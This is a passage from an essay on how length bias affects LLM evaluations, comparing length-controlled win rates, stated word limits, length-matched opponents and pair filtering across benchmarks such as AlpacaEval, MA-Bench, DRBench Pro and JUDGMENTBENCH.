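Scale AI, which works with the AI laboratories and sells training data and evaluations, publishes a ranking of this kind. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes comparisons that users make during ordinary chats. The company fits a Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons and controls for length, Markdown and loading time. Loading time partly depends on length, because long answers usually take longer to arrive, so the regression has to separate an advantage of writing more from a disadvantage of making people wait. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat ranked first and Claude Opus 4.1 second.

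AlpacaEval's regression also remains in use, on the original benchmark and elsewhere. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on preference training, reports both raw and length-controlled win rates. Its method improved the length-controlled rate for two of the four models trained.

In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation*, Chay-intr, Harnchang and colleagues (2026) applied the regression to translation, with an openly available Qwen model as the judge. Their results show that the corrected win rate for a whole test set can be lower than the rate for each of its parts. One of their models, ChindaMT-2B, had a corrected win rate against a rival of 82.7% when translating into Thai and 80.7% when translating into English, but 78.6% for both directions together. This can't happen with raw win rates, because each direction had 200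 test items and the raw rate for all 400 is the average of the raw rates for the two directions.

Chay-intr and colleagues refit the regression for each evaluation, so the combined set's length coefficient presumably differed from those of its two halves. Differences of two to four points are small beside a win rate of around 80%, but they would be enough to change which of two closely matched chat models wins.

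## 2024 to 2026: comparing answers written to the same length

Length-controlled win rates and style control estimate how a comparison would have turned out if both answers had been equally long. Other evaluators have tried to show the judge answers that are actually similar in length. They can state a limit in the request, pair each model with an opponent that writes about as much as it does, or let the models write freely and discard the pairs whose lengths differ. Only a stated limit lets a model plan for a length before it writes.

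### A word limit in the request

Someone who types "Give me information about Coco Gauff" might want two sentences or several pages. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), Yuan and colleagues argue that many requests have no correct length without more context, such as whether the user is reading on a phone or a laptop. They therefore add a length instruction to the request instead of correcting the scores for length afterwards.

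The length-limited version of AlpacaEval started with ordinary answers to each request from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. The shortest of the three set the word limit for that request and was the answer the tested model was compared with. The tested model received the request with a sentence added in front telling it to answer in, for example, 180 words or less. If its answer went over the limit, it lost automatically. Otherwise a GPT-4 judge compared the two answers, seeing the original request but not the limit.

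| | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate among answers within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24% |

The last column is the win rate divided by the share of answers that stayed within the limit. Llama 3 70B has the highest win rate overall, but GPT-4o won far more often when it kept to the limit. This ratio is only a rough guide to quality, because each model kept to the limit on a different set of requests.

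An automatic loss is a much harsher penalty than NIST's truncation. If the limit is 200 words, a 205-word answer loses the whole comparison, whereas at DUC it would have lost only its last five words. The penalty is defensible when a user has asked for a limit, since ignoring that request is a fault. But the win rate then depends on both how well a model writes and how well it keeps to the limit, so readers also need the violation rates, which Yuan and colleagues report.

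Length can still matter a little among answers that stay within the limit. The opponent's answer is exactly as long as the limit, so the tested model's answer can be as long but no longer. A judge who likes long answers will therefore favour models that use the full limit, as recall scoring did at DUC.

Yuan and colleagues also showed that training can prevent most violations of length limits. They started from ordinary preference data, in which people had preferred one answer to another, and added length limits to the requests. If the preferred answer has 180 words and the rejected one has 100, a limit of 190 words leaves the preference unchanged, but a limit of 140 reverses it because the longer answer exceeds the limit.

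After training on such pairs, Llama 2 70B exceeded the limit on 7.1% of requests, compared with 65.8% after ordinary preference training. Its win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.6%. Almost all of that gain came from staying within the limit more often, because the win rate among answers within the limit only rose from about 13% to 15%. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth of its original length, the model trained on the pairs still exceeded fewer than 10% of the limits, while the ordinarily trained model exceeded almost all of them.

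Yuan and colleagues also tested the length-controlled win rate by asking a Llama 3 8B model, trained to follow length instructions, for longer or shorter answers. The model's score on ordinary AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 29%. They take this as evidence that developers can still game the length correction. Some of the variation may reflect real differences in quality, though, because very short answers leave out useful information.

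### The same models with and without a limit

NIST never scored the same systems both with and without its length limits. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with twenty language models, most of them from 2026.

Their benchmark has ten invented military crises. For each one, a model reads ten to twelve documents and writes a mission analysis, the brief in which a planning staff states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and GPT-5.6 checks each brief against them. About 12% of the requirements describe a specific mistake, and a brief loses points for making it. A brief earns points for meeting the rest, which cover content, so a longer brief has more chances to earn points, as with coverage at DUC.

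The prompt limits the brief to 3,000 words, about the length of a real staff brief. It says that anything beyond the limit will be discarded before grading and advises the model to cover every section before adding depth to any. A perfect brief scores 1. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then ran all the models again without the limit.

| | With the limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between length and score | 0.26 | 0.70 |
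| Claude Opus 5: score | 0.514 | 0.699 |
| GPT-6 Astra: score | 0.485 | 0.562 |
| GPT-6 Astra: average words | 2,333 | 7,084 |
| GPT-5.4: score | 0.370 | 0.493 |
| GPT-5.4: average words | 2,111 | 5,898 |

GPT-6 Astra scores higher than the older GPT-5.4 whether both models write with a length limit or without one. But GPT-5.4's briefs without a limit score slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra's briefs with one, so anyone who compared those two scores would pick the wrong model. A length difference of this size can hide the improvement from one model generation to the next.

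The two rankings have a correlation of 0.95, which for twenty models corresponds to a typical move of a little under two places. The limit therefore hardly affects which models look strong or weak, but it can affect which one comes first. Claude Opus 5 was third with the limit and first without it, though this change should be treated with some caution because each score is uncertain by about ±0.08, more than the gap between neighbouring models.

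A better model may have more to say, so the correlation of 0.70 doesn't prove that the unlimited scores were unfair. Eighteen of the twenty models scored higher without the limit, and the overall average rose by 0.098. Those eighteen evidently had more relevant content than fits into 3,000 words. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that the length-limited version tests prioritization as well as knowledge.

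### How well models keep to a length

Many of these models ignored the limit, although the prompt stated the consequence. Of the 660 briefs in the main comparison, 289 ran over.

| | Average words before cutting | Briefs over 3,000 words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 3,315 | 23 of 30 | 0.574 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3,341 | 25 of 30 | 0.540 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 | 0.514 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 | 0.485 |
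| Qwen3.8 Max | 2,416 | 0 of 30 | 0.410 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 | 0.371 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 | 0 of 50 | 0.340 |

The three highest-scoring models usually exceeded the 3,000-word limit, so their truncated answers used all the available words, while GPT-6 Astra left an average of 667 unused. Under Yuan and colleagues' rule, which disqualifies answers over the limit, Claude Opus 5 would have lost 27 of its 30 comparisons. The choice between truncation and disqualification can therefore matter more than the limit. Exceeding the limit does not guarantee a good score, as Gemini 3.8 Flash shows, and it risks losing the last sections of the brief to truncation.

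Texts written under a limit can also differ in length, because a cautious model may stay well below it. Stating a limit can even make a terse model write more. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2,090 words with the limit and fewer than 1,800 without it.

Exact targets are harder to meet than upper limits because a model can miss them by writing too little as well as too much. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested how well models follow length instructions across tasks and languages and found them generally unreliable, especially for long texts. The models often fell far short of the output lengths their developers advertised.

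More recent models come closer to the requested length on short texts. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), models wrote passages to a requested word count and reading difficulty. The average deviation from the word count was 7.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 8.1% for GPT-5 mini and 11.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the program asked them to try again when the length was too far off, and they needed about two attempts per passage. A deviation of 10% would still be a large improvement on most comparisons without a set length, in which one answer is often 50% longer than the other.

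Models miss length targets partly because they don't keep an explicit count as they write. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) fed the running length back to the model during generation, with no further training. This brought summaries and biographies consistently closer to their targets in tokens, words or sentences while maintaining the quality of the text.

### A target of 1,200 words for research reports

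A deep research agent searches for sources and writes a report on an open question. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores these reports against a hidden checklist of facts. The checklist is organised as a tree so that a report gets credit for covering many directions and for following each one in depth. The agents choose how much to write. Gemma 4 31B averaged 630 words, and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research averaged 8,987.

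Seven of the sixteen agents are language models that Huang and colleagues ran with identical search tools and research budgets. Among those seven, the order by score is the same as the order by length, apart from one tie. The pattern doesn't hold across all sixteen agents. Grok 4.5 came second with 1,732 words per report, and Perplexity's agent came sixth with five times as many.

Huang and colleagues reran the seven models on 24 of their 144 questions with a target of 1,200 words:

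| | Score at default length | Score with the target | Words at default length | Words with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 49.1 | 43.3 | 2,252 | 1,198 |
| GLM 5.2 | 45.2 | 44.3 | 1,622 | 1,496 |
| MiniMax M3 | 45.1 | 41.9 | 1,899 | 1,350 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.2 | 38.2 | 1,448 | 1,225 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 38.1 | 1,308 | 1,239 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 35.8 | 33.4 | 878 | 1,163 |
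| Gemma 4 31B | 32.1 | 34.0 | 643 | 1,035 |

The same three models lead, but GLM 5.2 overtakes Qwen3.8 Max. The gap between the best and worst scores shrinks from 17 points to 11, which suggests that length accounted for about a third of the original gap. The two DeepSeek models were more than six points apart at their default lengths but are practically tied when given the target length.

GLM 5.2's first place is doubtful, because its lead is only one point and it wrote 25% more than the target, while Qwen3.8 Max hit the target almost exactly. As at DUC before 2004, answers that exceeded the target were not truncated, so GLM 5.2 kept any points it gained from its extra 300 words. The scores are also noisy. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 1.2 points while writing slightly less, and Qwen3.7 Plus lost 2.4 while writing a third more. Each model repeated its research from scratch, so some of these changes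 may come from what it happened to find.

Huang and colleagues don't want a common length for their main ranking. They argue that covering more facts takes more space, and that a fixed length also requires agents to compress and select, which changes what the benchmark measures. The objection is reasonable given that they want to know how much of a subject an agent covers, since 1,200 words can't hold everything a good agent finds.

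But selection affects the scores even without a target length. For the same seven models, Huang and colleagues checked which facts from the retrieved material appeared in the final report, and 47% of the facts that the material fully covered were missing. Huang and colleagues differ from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues on whether choosing what to leave out is part of the skill they are testing, and the staff officer who asks for a brief presumably thinks it is.

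### An opponent of about the same length

An evaluator can adjust the length of the reference answer instead of restricting the tested model. Hu and colleagues did this in AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer every request five times, once in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The tested model then answers without a limit. The program counts the words in its answer, picks the reference answer from the same band, and shows both to the judge.

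Before using the five sets as opponents, Hu and colleagues compared each with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers. The results show how far one model can move its own win rate by changing its length:

| Requested length | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 364 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Up to 200 words | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200 to 400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400 to 600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
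| 600 to 800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800 to 1,000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The regression does well for the first four bands, where it narrows the range of win rates from 50 points to about ten. For the longest answers, it lowers the raw win rate from 67% to 36%, which is below the adjusted rate for the 146-word answers. The longest answers average 550 words more than the baseline's, so the regression probably had few pairs of answers with similar lengths to fit.

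Comparing answers of similar length removes much of what a model can gain from a wordier style. When Hu and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to give richly detailed, relevant and logical answers, its win rate against its ordinary answers rose from 50% to 70.2%. Against reference answers of similar length, its win rate was 57.8%, which removed about 60% of the gain.

Matching answer lengths had a smaller effect on the measured gains from preference training. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimization, a common way of training on preference pairs. The training lengthened the largest model's answers from 184 to 267 words. It raised that model's win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points when the opposing answers were matched in length. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore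 remained after lengths were matched, though some of it was due to longer answers.

Hu and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and technology workers to judge the same pairs as the LLM judge:

| GPT-4 Turbo's answers | People, ordinary opponent | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched opponent | LLM judge, matched opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
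| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

When opponents are matched for length, the judge's figure is within about one point of the human figure each time. With ordinary opponents, the length-controlled win rate differs from the human figure by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

This comparison is unfair to the regression. The regression is meant to remove the effect of length, but length also influences people judging an ordinary pair, so its results should differ from theirs. By the same test, the uncorrected win rate would look better than the corrected one. Human verdicts on matched pairs are a more suitable standard, and the length-controlled win rate differs from them by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. Those errors are still much larger than the errors from matching, but far smaller than 24 points.

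AdapAlpaca's 200-word bands are wide for short answers, so it can compare a 50-word answer with a 150-word reference. This may be one reason the concise answers still lost about 70% of their matched comparisons.

Models that write at different lengths are also compared with different references. If one model writes 150 words and wins 40% of the time, and another writes 700 words and wins 35%, we can conclude that the first is better only if GPT-4 Turbo's references are equally good at both lengths. Hu and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations, and their results give a reason to doubt it. References of 800 to 1,000 words did worse against ordinary answers than those of 600 to 800, even though the judge favors longer answers. A model that rambles for 900 words may therefore be compared with a weaker reference.

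Matching lengths also cannot penalize a model for choosing the wrong length. One request was to say whether a tweet is offensive. Hu and colleagues generated an answer several hundred words long, and people preferred the short reference because the question didn't need so much text. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the long answer. When the reference was equally long, people and GPT-4 Turbo agreed, but the answer's main fault, its excessive length, no longer put it at a disadvantage.

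### Keeping only the pairs of similar length

It takes even less work to collect ordinary answers and discard the pairs whose lengths differ too much. Chacón Sartori and García (2026), in *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, use this as a check on systems that answer questions from scientific papers. Such a system selects passages from the papers, and a language model then writes an answer based on them.

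The "fixed budget" in the paper's title refers mainly to the passages. Every selection method picks from the same 100 candidate passages and may pass on at most 2,000 tokens of text. GPT-5.4 mini writes all the answers, which can be any length up to 300 tokens. Since the model and its settings never change, a difference in length must come from the passages it received.

Chacón Sartori and García compared their own selection program with a simple one that takes the most similar passages until the budget runs out. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the answers to 200 questions in computer science and 200 in materials science. They had decided in advance to look separately at pairs that differed by no more than 200 characters, roughly 30 words. These are their program's win rates:

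| Largest difference in length | Computer science | Materials science |
|---|---|---|
| 50 characters | 44.8% | 54.8% |
| 100 characters | 50.9% | 58.7% |
| 200 characters | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| 400 characters | 53.3% | 56.3% |
| No limit | 57.4% | 58.9% |

Among answers of similar length, the program's advantage disappears in computer science, with a 95% confidence interval of 39.8% to 60.4%. In materials science most of the advantage remains, but the length restriction excludes about half of the pairs, and the interval is 46.4% to 65.2%. Neither result rules out a tie, and the data can't establish that the two fields differ.

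The matching was also incomplete. Among the matched pairs in materials science, the program's answer was longer 63 times and shorter 44 times.

Discarding pairs can also hide a real improvement, because length is a mediator here. Suppose the program finds an extra relevant passage for half of the questions, and GPT-5.4 mini uses it to write two more sentences. Those pairs now differ by more than 200 characters, so the filter removes the questions on which the program helped. The remaining pairs show a tie, although the program is better. Chacón Sartori and García suggest that in materials science, better evidence may show up as longer answers. The filter removes such pairs whether the longer answer won because of better evidence or because the judge merely likes length.

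### Making the weaker document the longer one

Filtering fails completely if the better text is almost always the longer one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *JUDGMENTBENCH* with 30 legal tasks, such as drafting an argument or summarizing a statute for a client. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to produce excellent, good and intermediate versions by varying six qualities, including analytical depth, completeness and precision. Practising lawyers compared the versions in pairs and chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time.

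But the better version was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, and the excellent documents were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. A lawyer who considered only length would therefore have seemed very good at judging quality.

The lawyers chose the better version 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences in length and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, with no clear trend in between. This could mean that length hardly mattered, or that the lawyers noticed which document was longer but didn't care by how much.

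Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the difference. They kept each excellent document and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one with this target length:

target = 2 × length of the excellent document − length of the weaker document

If the excellent document has 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the target for the weaker one is 1,400, which makes it 400 words longer instead of 400 words shorter. Claude received the same quality instructions as before, plus the requested length. The researchers accepted the first complete version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent document. If a version missed, they adjusted the requested length and tried again.

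Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the new documents in place of the old weaker ones. These are the win rates of the excellent documents:

| | Pairs | Excellent document longer | Excellent document shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop is 26.7 points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1). Experienced lawyers judging legal work went from clearly preferring the excellent documents to choosing them less than half the time.

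Yang and colleagues use a simple model to divide the original advantage into two parts. L is the part associated with length, and Q is everything else:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 points. Q is their average minus 50%, or 7.0 points. The excellent documents were originally 20.3 points above a tie, so about 66% of that advantage is associated with length. The model predicts a win rate of 57% at equal length. The estimate is imprecise, since the confidence interval for the share not associated with length runs from 6% to 57%.

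The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the comparison changes. Yang and colleagues warn that even under these assumptions L is not a measure of bias, because longer documents may contain more useful analysis. Claude has to add content to get from 600 words to 1,400, and some of it may be a point that a client needs to know. Completeness was one of the six qualities meant to make the excellent version better, so a longer "intermediate" document may no longer be intermediate in quality.

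Rewriting a document, or selecting the first version that hits a word count, can also change its quality in ways unrelated to length. Having Claude rewrite some of the weaker documents at their original length would show how much of the drop comes from the rewriting. To separate substance from padding, the lawyers would also have to judge versions lengthened without adding analysis, like the expanded answers Soumik used to test LLM judges.

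## Should a fixed budget replace the correction?

A win rate under a word limit and a length-controlled win rate are both meant to compare models at equal length, but they measure different things. Under a limit of 150 words, each model is told the limit and writes a new answer, and the judge compares these answers. The length-controlled win rate uses the answers the models wrote at their default lengths, and a regression estimates how the judge would have voted if length had no effect.

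Suppose a model usually answers a question about mortgages in 400 words, explaining the terms and then working through three examples. If the user allows only 150 words, the model has to choose which example to keep, if any. The length-controlled win rate contains no information about that choice, because it is calculated from answers written without the limit.

For example, the model Yang and colleagues fitted predicts that if the legal documents from the previous section were equal in length, the excellent ones would beat the intermediate ones 58.6% of the time and the good ones 54.6% of the time. But Claude never had to write an excellent and an intermediate document in the same number of words, and an excellent document cut to fit might lose the analysis that made it excellent.

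A fixed budget therefore suits a buyer who knows how long the text can be, or a researcher who wants to know whether a training method made a model better at selecting and compressing content. The regression suits anyone who already has the votes, such as Arena, which can't have its 9.2 million votes cast again on shorter answers. It also helps check how far a leaderboard position depends on the judge's taste for length. Neither method measures how satisfied people are with a model's ordinary answers. Their uncorrected votes are more direct evidence of that.

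### What a limit settles

Anyone can check a limit by counting words. Correcting for length requires a regression to estimate how much length influenced the judge, and there may be little data to base that estimate on, as with the model whose answers are all hundreds of words longer than the baseline's.

The advantage of longer answers also varies between settings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured it for LLM judges of medical answers. On one set of questions, answers that were twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher. On a set of medical conversations, the gain was 1.66 places with two turns and 3.00 with six. These figures compare answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and they control for which model wrote each answer. A coefficient fitted to the two-turn conversations would have corrected for little more than half of the effect at six turns.

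Padding also gains nothing beyond a limit if the evaluator cuts the text there. Some texts have a real limit, such as headlines in a phone app, which are cut off if they don't fit the display. If only eight words fit, a corrected comparison of 20-word headlines doesn't help a publisher choose a model to write them. NIST had this kind of application in mind when it abolished the bonus for brevity.

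But a shared limit doesn't guarantee equal lengths. In *RECOM* (2026), five models answered questions from Reddit under the same instruction to stay below 50 words. Their average lengths ranged from 11.9 to 32.8 words, so the wordiest model wrote 2.8 times as much as the tersest. The Reddit users' replies had a median of 17 words, which suggests that the task didn't need 50.

A limit equalises lengths only if every model's output would otherwise exceed it. If not, the evaluator has to set a target length or go back to using regression to correct for the remaining difference. Supporters of limits can reply that correcting for a gap of, say, 20 words requires far less guesswork than correcting for a gap of 400.

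### How much people want to read

The main objection to a common length limit is that deciding how much to write is part of being helpful. An early version of the Model Spec, in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave, lists "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" as a default behaviour. A fixed budget tests whether a model respects a limit, but not whether it answers at a suitable length when no limit is given, such as one word for a question about the capital of France.

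Models also differ in how long their replies are by default. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment in which people talked with three assistants, the median first reply was 191 words for Claude, 151 for ChatGPT and 87 for Gemini. A target of 150 words would make Claude cut a fifth of its text, barely change ChatGPT's length and make Gemini write 70% more. The comparison would be fair in that the replies would be equally long, but it would judge Gemini on longer answers than its users usually see.

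The length people want varies with the request, as Kaisser and colleagues found for search results (2008, cited by Sun and colleagues). For assistants, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It reanalyses a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Each person saw up to four answers to the same request.

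Chen and colleagues measured twelve features, and length had the strongest association with the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, after allowing for which model wrote it. The effect was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics, and it grew with the length of the request.

The people also differed in how much detail they wanted. At least once, 24% asked for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% asked for a shorter one. The true shares are probably higher, because the software that searched their comments found only about a fifth of such requests. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. Chen and colleagues estimate that someone who did so in all their other conversations would hardly reward length at all. A site-wide length coefficient like Arena's averages over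 all these people and requests.

The median answer in this data had 57 words. The ratings are therefore good evidence that people often want more than a short paragraph, but little evidence about whether anyone prefers 600 words to 300.

Ratings may also differ from what people do with an answer. In a small study of health chatbots, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants tended to scan the longer answers for relevant information, but when asked about length, they tended to say they valued those answers. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in a tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. The tutoring study did not vary length experimentally, and students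 who are badly stuck may get longer explanations.

A larger study found that longer answers were not consistently harder for people to follow. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money and health, nearly all of them with ChatGPT, looking for users who repeated a request or wrote that they couldn't follow the answer. The effect of length depended on other things, such as how varied the vocabulary was. In the finance conversations, complex research tasks also went with about twice the odds of a repeated request.

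These problems make a single limit for every request hard to defend, but they don't justify the correction. A length-controlled win rate also holds length fixed, so it gives a model no credit for sensibly answering one request in a word and another in 500. Only the uncorrected comparison rewards a good choice of length, but it is also the comparison that a judge's bias distorts the most. An evaluator who cares about that choice could measure how useful the answers are to readers, as SUMMAC did in 1998 when it timed its analysts.

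### Two models and three budgets

A single budget has another weakness. Suppose two models answer the same 800 requests at three lengths, and a judge decides whether each answer is good enough.

| Budget | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 55% | 40% | A by 15 |
| 150 words | 62% | 60% | A by 2 |
| 400 words | 64% | 75% | B by 11 |

Model A is good at picking out the most important point but has little to add, while Model B needs more words but uses them well. If the scores change steadily between budgets, the two curves cross at about 190 words. An organiser would therefore name A the winner with a budget of 150 words and B with a budget of 400, though A's two-point lead at 150 could easily be chance with 800 requests.

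If the three budgets are averaged, whether A or B comes out ahead depends on the weights, which somebody has to choose. If half of all users need 50 words, 30% need 150 and 20% need 400, A scores 58.9% and B 53.0%. If the shares for 50 and 400 words are swapped, B leads 63.5% to 61.6%.

A regression doesn't avoid the problem either. Arena's uses one length coefficient for all models, so it estimates the same gap between two models at 50 words each as at 400, and can't represent curves that cross. If A and B competed on Arena, their scores would depend on how long the answers happened to be.

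AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is a prediction of how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's, which averaged 364 words by Hu and colleagues' count. So it has a length budget too, though few leaderboard readers would know what it is. At 364 words, B would lead A by about nine points.

At DUC in 2001 and 2002, the order of the systems changed little with the target length, though more in 2001 than NIST's summary suggests. If assistants behaved the same way, one length budget would be enough to compare them, but there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

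According to *DUC in context*, DUC systems mostly copied sentences from the source. If a program ranks sentences and prints them from the top, its 200-word summary will largely contain its 50-word summary, so a good ranking helps at both lengths. An assistant writes a different answer for each length, and a model that explains well at 400 words may be poor at condensing. DUC also tested only news summaries, whereas people ask an assistant for everything from the date of an event to a business plan.

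The retrospective also reports that most automatic summaries did not differ significantly in coverage, although the best and worst usually did. A stable ranking therefore mostly means that strong systems stayed ahead of weak ones. It helps little in choosing between two leading chat models, which may be a few points apart.

Sun and colleagues tested news summarizers at many lengths. Copying the opening of an article beat picking random sentences at every length. But below 100 words, the range in which most neural systems of the time wrote, some systems' scores overlapped and their ranking changed with length.

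The mostly stable rankings in MA-Bench and DRBench Pro are encouraging, but the set lengths were 3,000 and 1,200 words, and neither benchmark tested a limit as short as 50 words.

### What developers would train for

A correction removes most of the incentive to write more, but developers can then look for whatever the formula misses.

Under a fixed budget, developers would train models to fit as much content as possible into the space, as the DUC teams did. This is a more useful skill than padding, since the model has to select the most important points. But a model might learn to be concise only when given a limit. A developer could top a 150-word benchmark with an assistant that still rambles in ordinary chat, because its default length would not affect the score.

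Supporters of limits might say that default length shouldn't affect the ranking, because developers can then set it to suit their users. Developers already make such changes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 was meant to give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". This argument is only partly convincing, because developers also train on preferences, which reward length regardless of how the leaderboard treats it.

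Default length isn't easy to adjust in isolation either. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. OpenAI had intended the update to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. In its notes, OpenAI didn't explain the connection, and there may not have been a direct one. Still, an evaluation that pushes developers to change how much their models write may change other behaviour too.

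### Curves, paired scores and limits for each request

An evaluator could test several budgets instead of choosing one and publish the curve, as NIST did with its first target lengths. In the invented example, somebody with a 50-word text box would pick Model A, and somebody commissioning 400-word explanations would pick B. Three budgets require three times as many answers and verdicts as one, which is affordable with an LLM judge but expensive with lawyers. An evaluator who needs a single number for a leaderboard would also have to publish the weight given to each budget, ideally based on how much people usually want to read.

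It takes less work to report one limited score beside the unlimited one, as MA-Bench does. Suppose model A writes 150 words by default and model B writes 400. With no limit, 75% of B's answers are good, compared with 62% of A's. With a 150-word limit, B drops to 60% and A stays at 62%. A reader can see that B's advantage comes with its longer answers, and can decide whether 13 more good answers in every hundred are worth reading 250 extra words each time. That decision depends on how much the reader values their time, which a regression on a judge's votes can't measure.

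Scores with and without a length correction can also be compared without collecting new answers. Weng and colleagues did this on Arena-Hard-v2, using the same answers and verdicts for both scores. With the length term included, their training method still came close to training for quality alone and still beat two other methods of controlling length. Whether to correct for length matters less when both scores lead to the same conclusion. If the conclusions differ, the existing answers can't show what the terser model would have done with a longer limit.

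A limit for each request would answer the objection that one length can't suit everything. The limits that Yuan and colleagues set came from other models' answers, so they inherited those models' habits. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, started from the request instead. For 304 simple prompts, they wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient. For "Who wrote 1984?" that is "George Orwell", at 13 characters. A model's score on a prompt is its excess length:

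excess = max(0, length of the answer − length of the minimal answer)

They tested 76 models on three kinds of prompt: empty or unclear messages, where a short request for clarification is enough, factual questions, and requests for one line of code. These are the median excess lengths in characters for five of the ten tersest models:

| | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
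| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30 | 42 | 155 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest excess of all 76 models, although it dates from 2023. The other four are each terse on one kind of prompt and wordy on another, so a model's average length is a poor guide to where it writes too much. A correction based on overall length differences would miss this variation, and so would a 150-word budget, because it is far too loose for any of these prompts.

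The formula shouldn't be used on its own to rank models, because an empty reply has an excess of zero, the best possible score. Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether answers were correct, reasoning that nearly any assistant can answer such easy questions. That is reasonable for a diagnostic test, but a developer with something to gain could exploit it, much as a blank page could earn points under NIST's 2002 bonus. Using the minimal answers to set length limits would be safer. For example, an evaluator could cut off each reply at twice the minimal length and have a judge compare what remains.

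This works only where people agree on what is sufficient. Borisov and colleagues revised or removed any prompt that caused repeated disagreement, and acknowledge that there is no universal standard for response length. Someone who asks for information about a tennis player, or for advice about a divorce, could reasonably want 50 words or 1,000. For requests like these, the evaluator would have to either test several budgets or state a purpose and a reader for each prompt, as NIST did when it described someone following the news on a mobile device.

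Arena could test length limits on real users' requests by adding a randomly chosen limit to a small share of its battles. The votes would show whether models keep the same ranking at 50, 150 and 400 words. This would also be a version of the randomised trial that LMSYS had hoped to run. But many of the limits would not suit the request, and some users who wanted an essay would get a 50-word answer.
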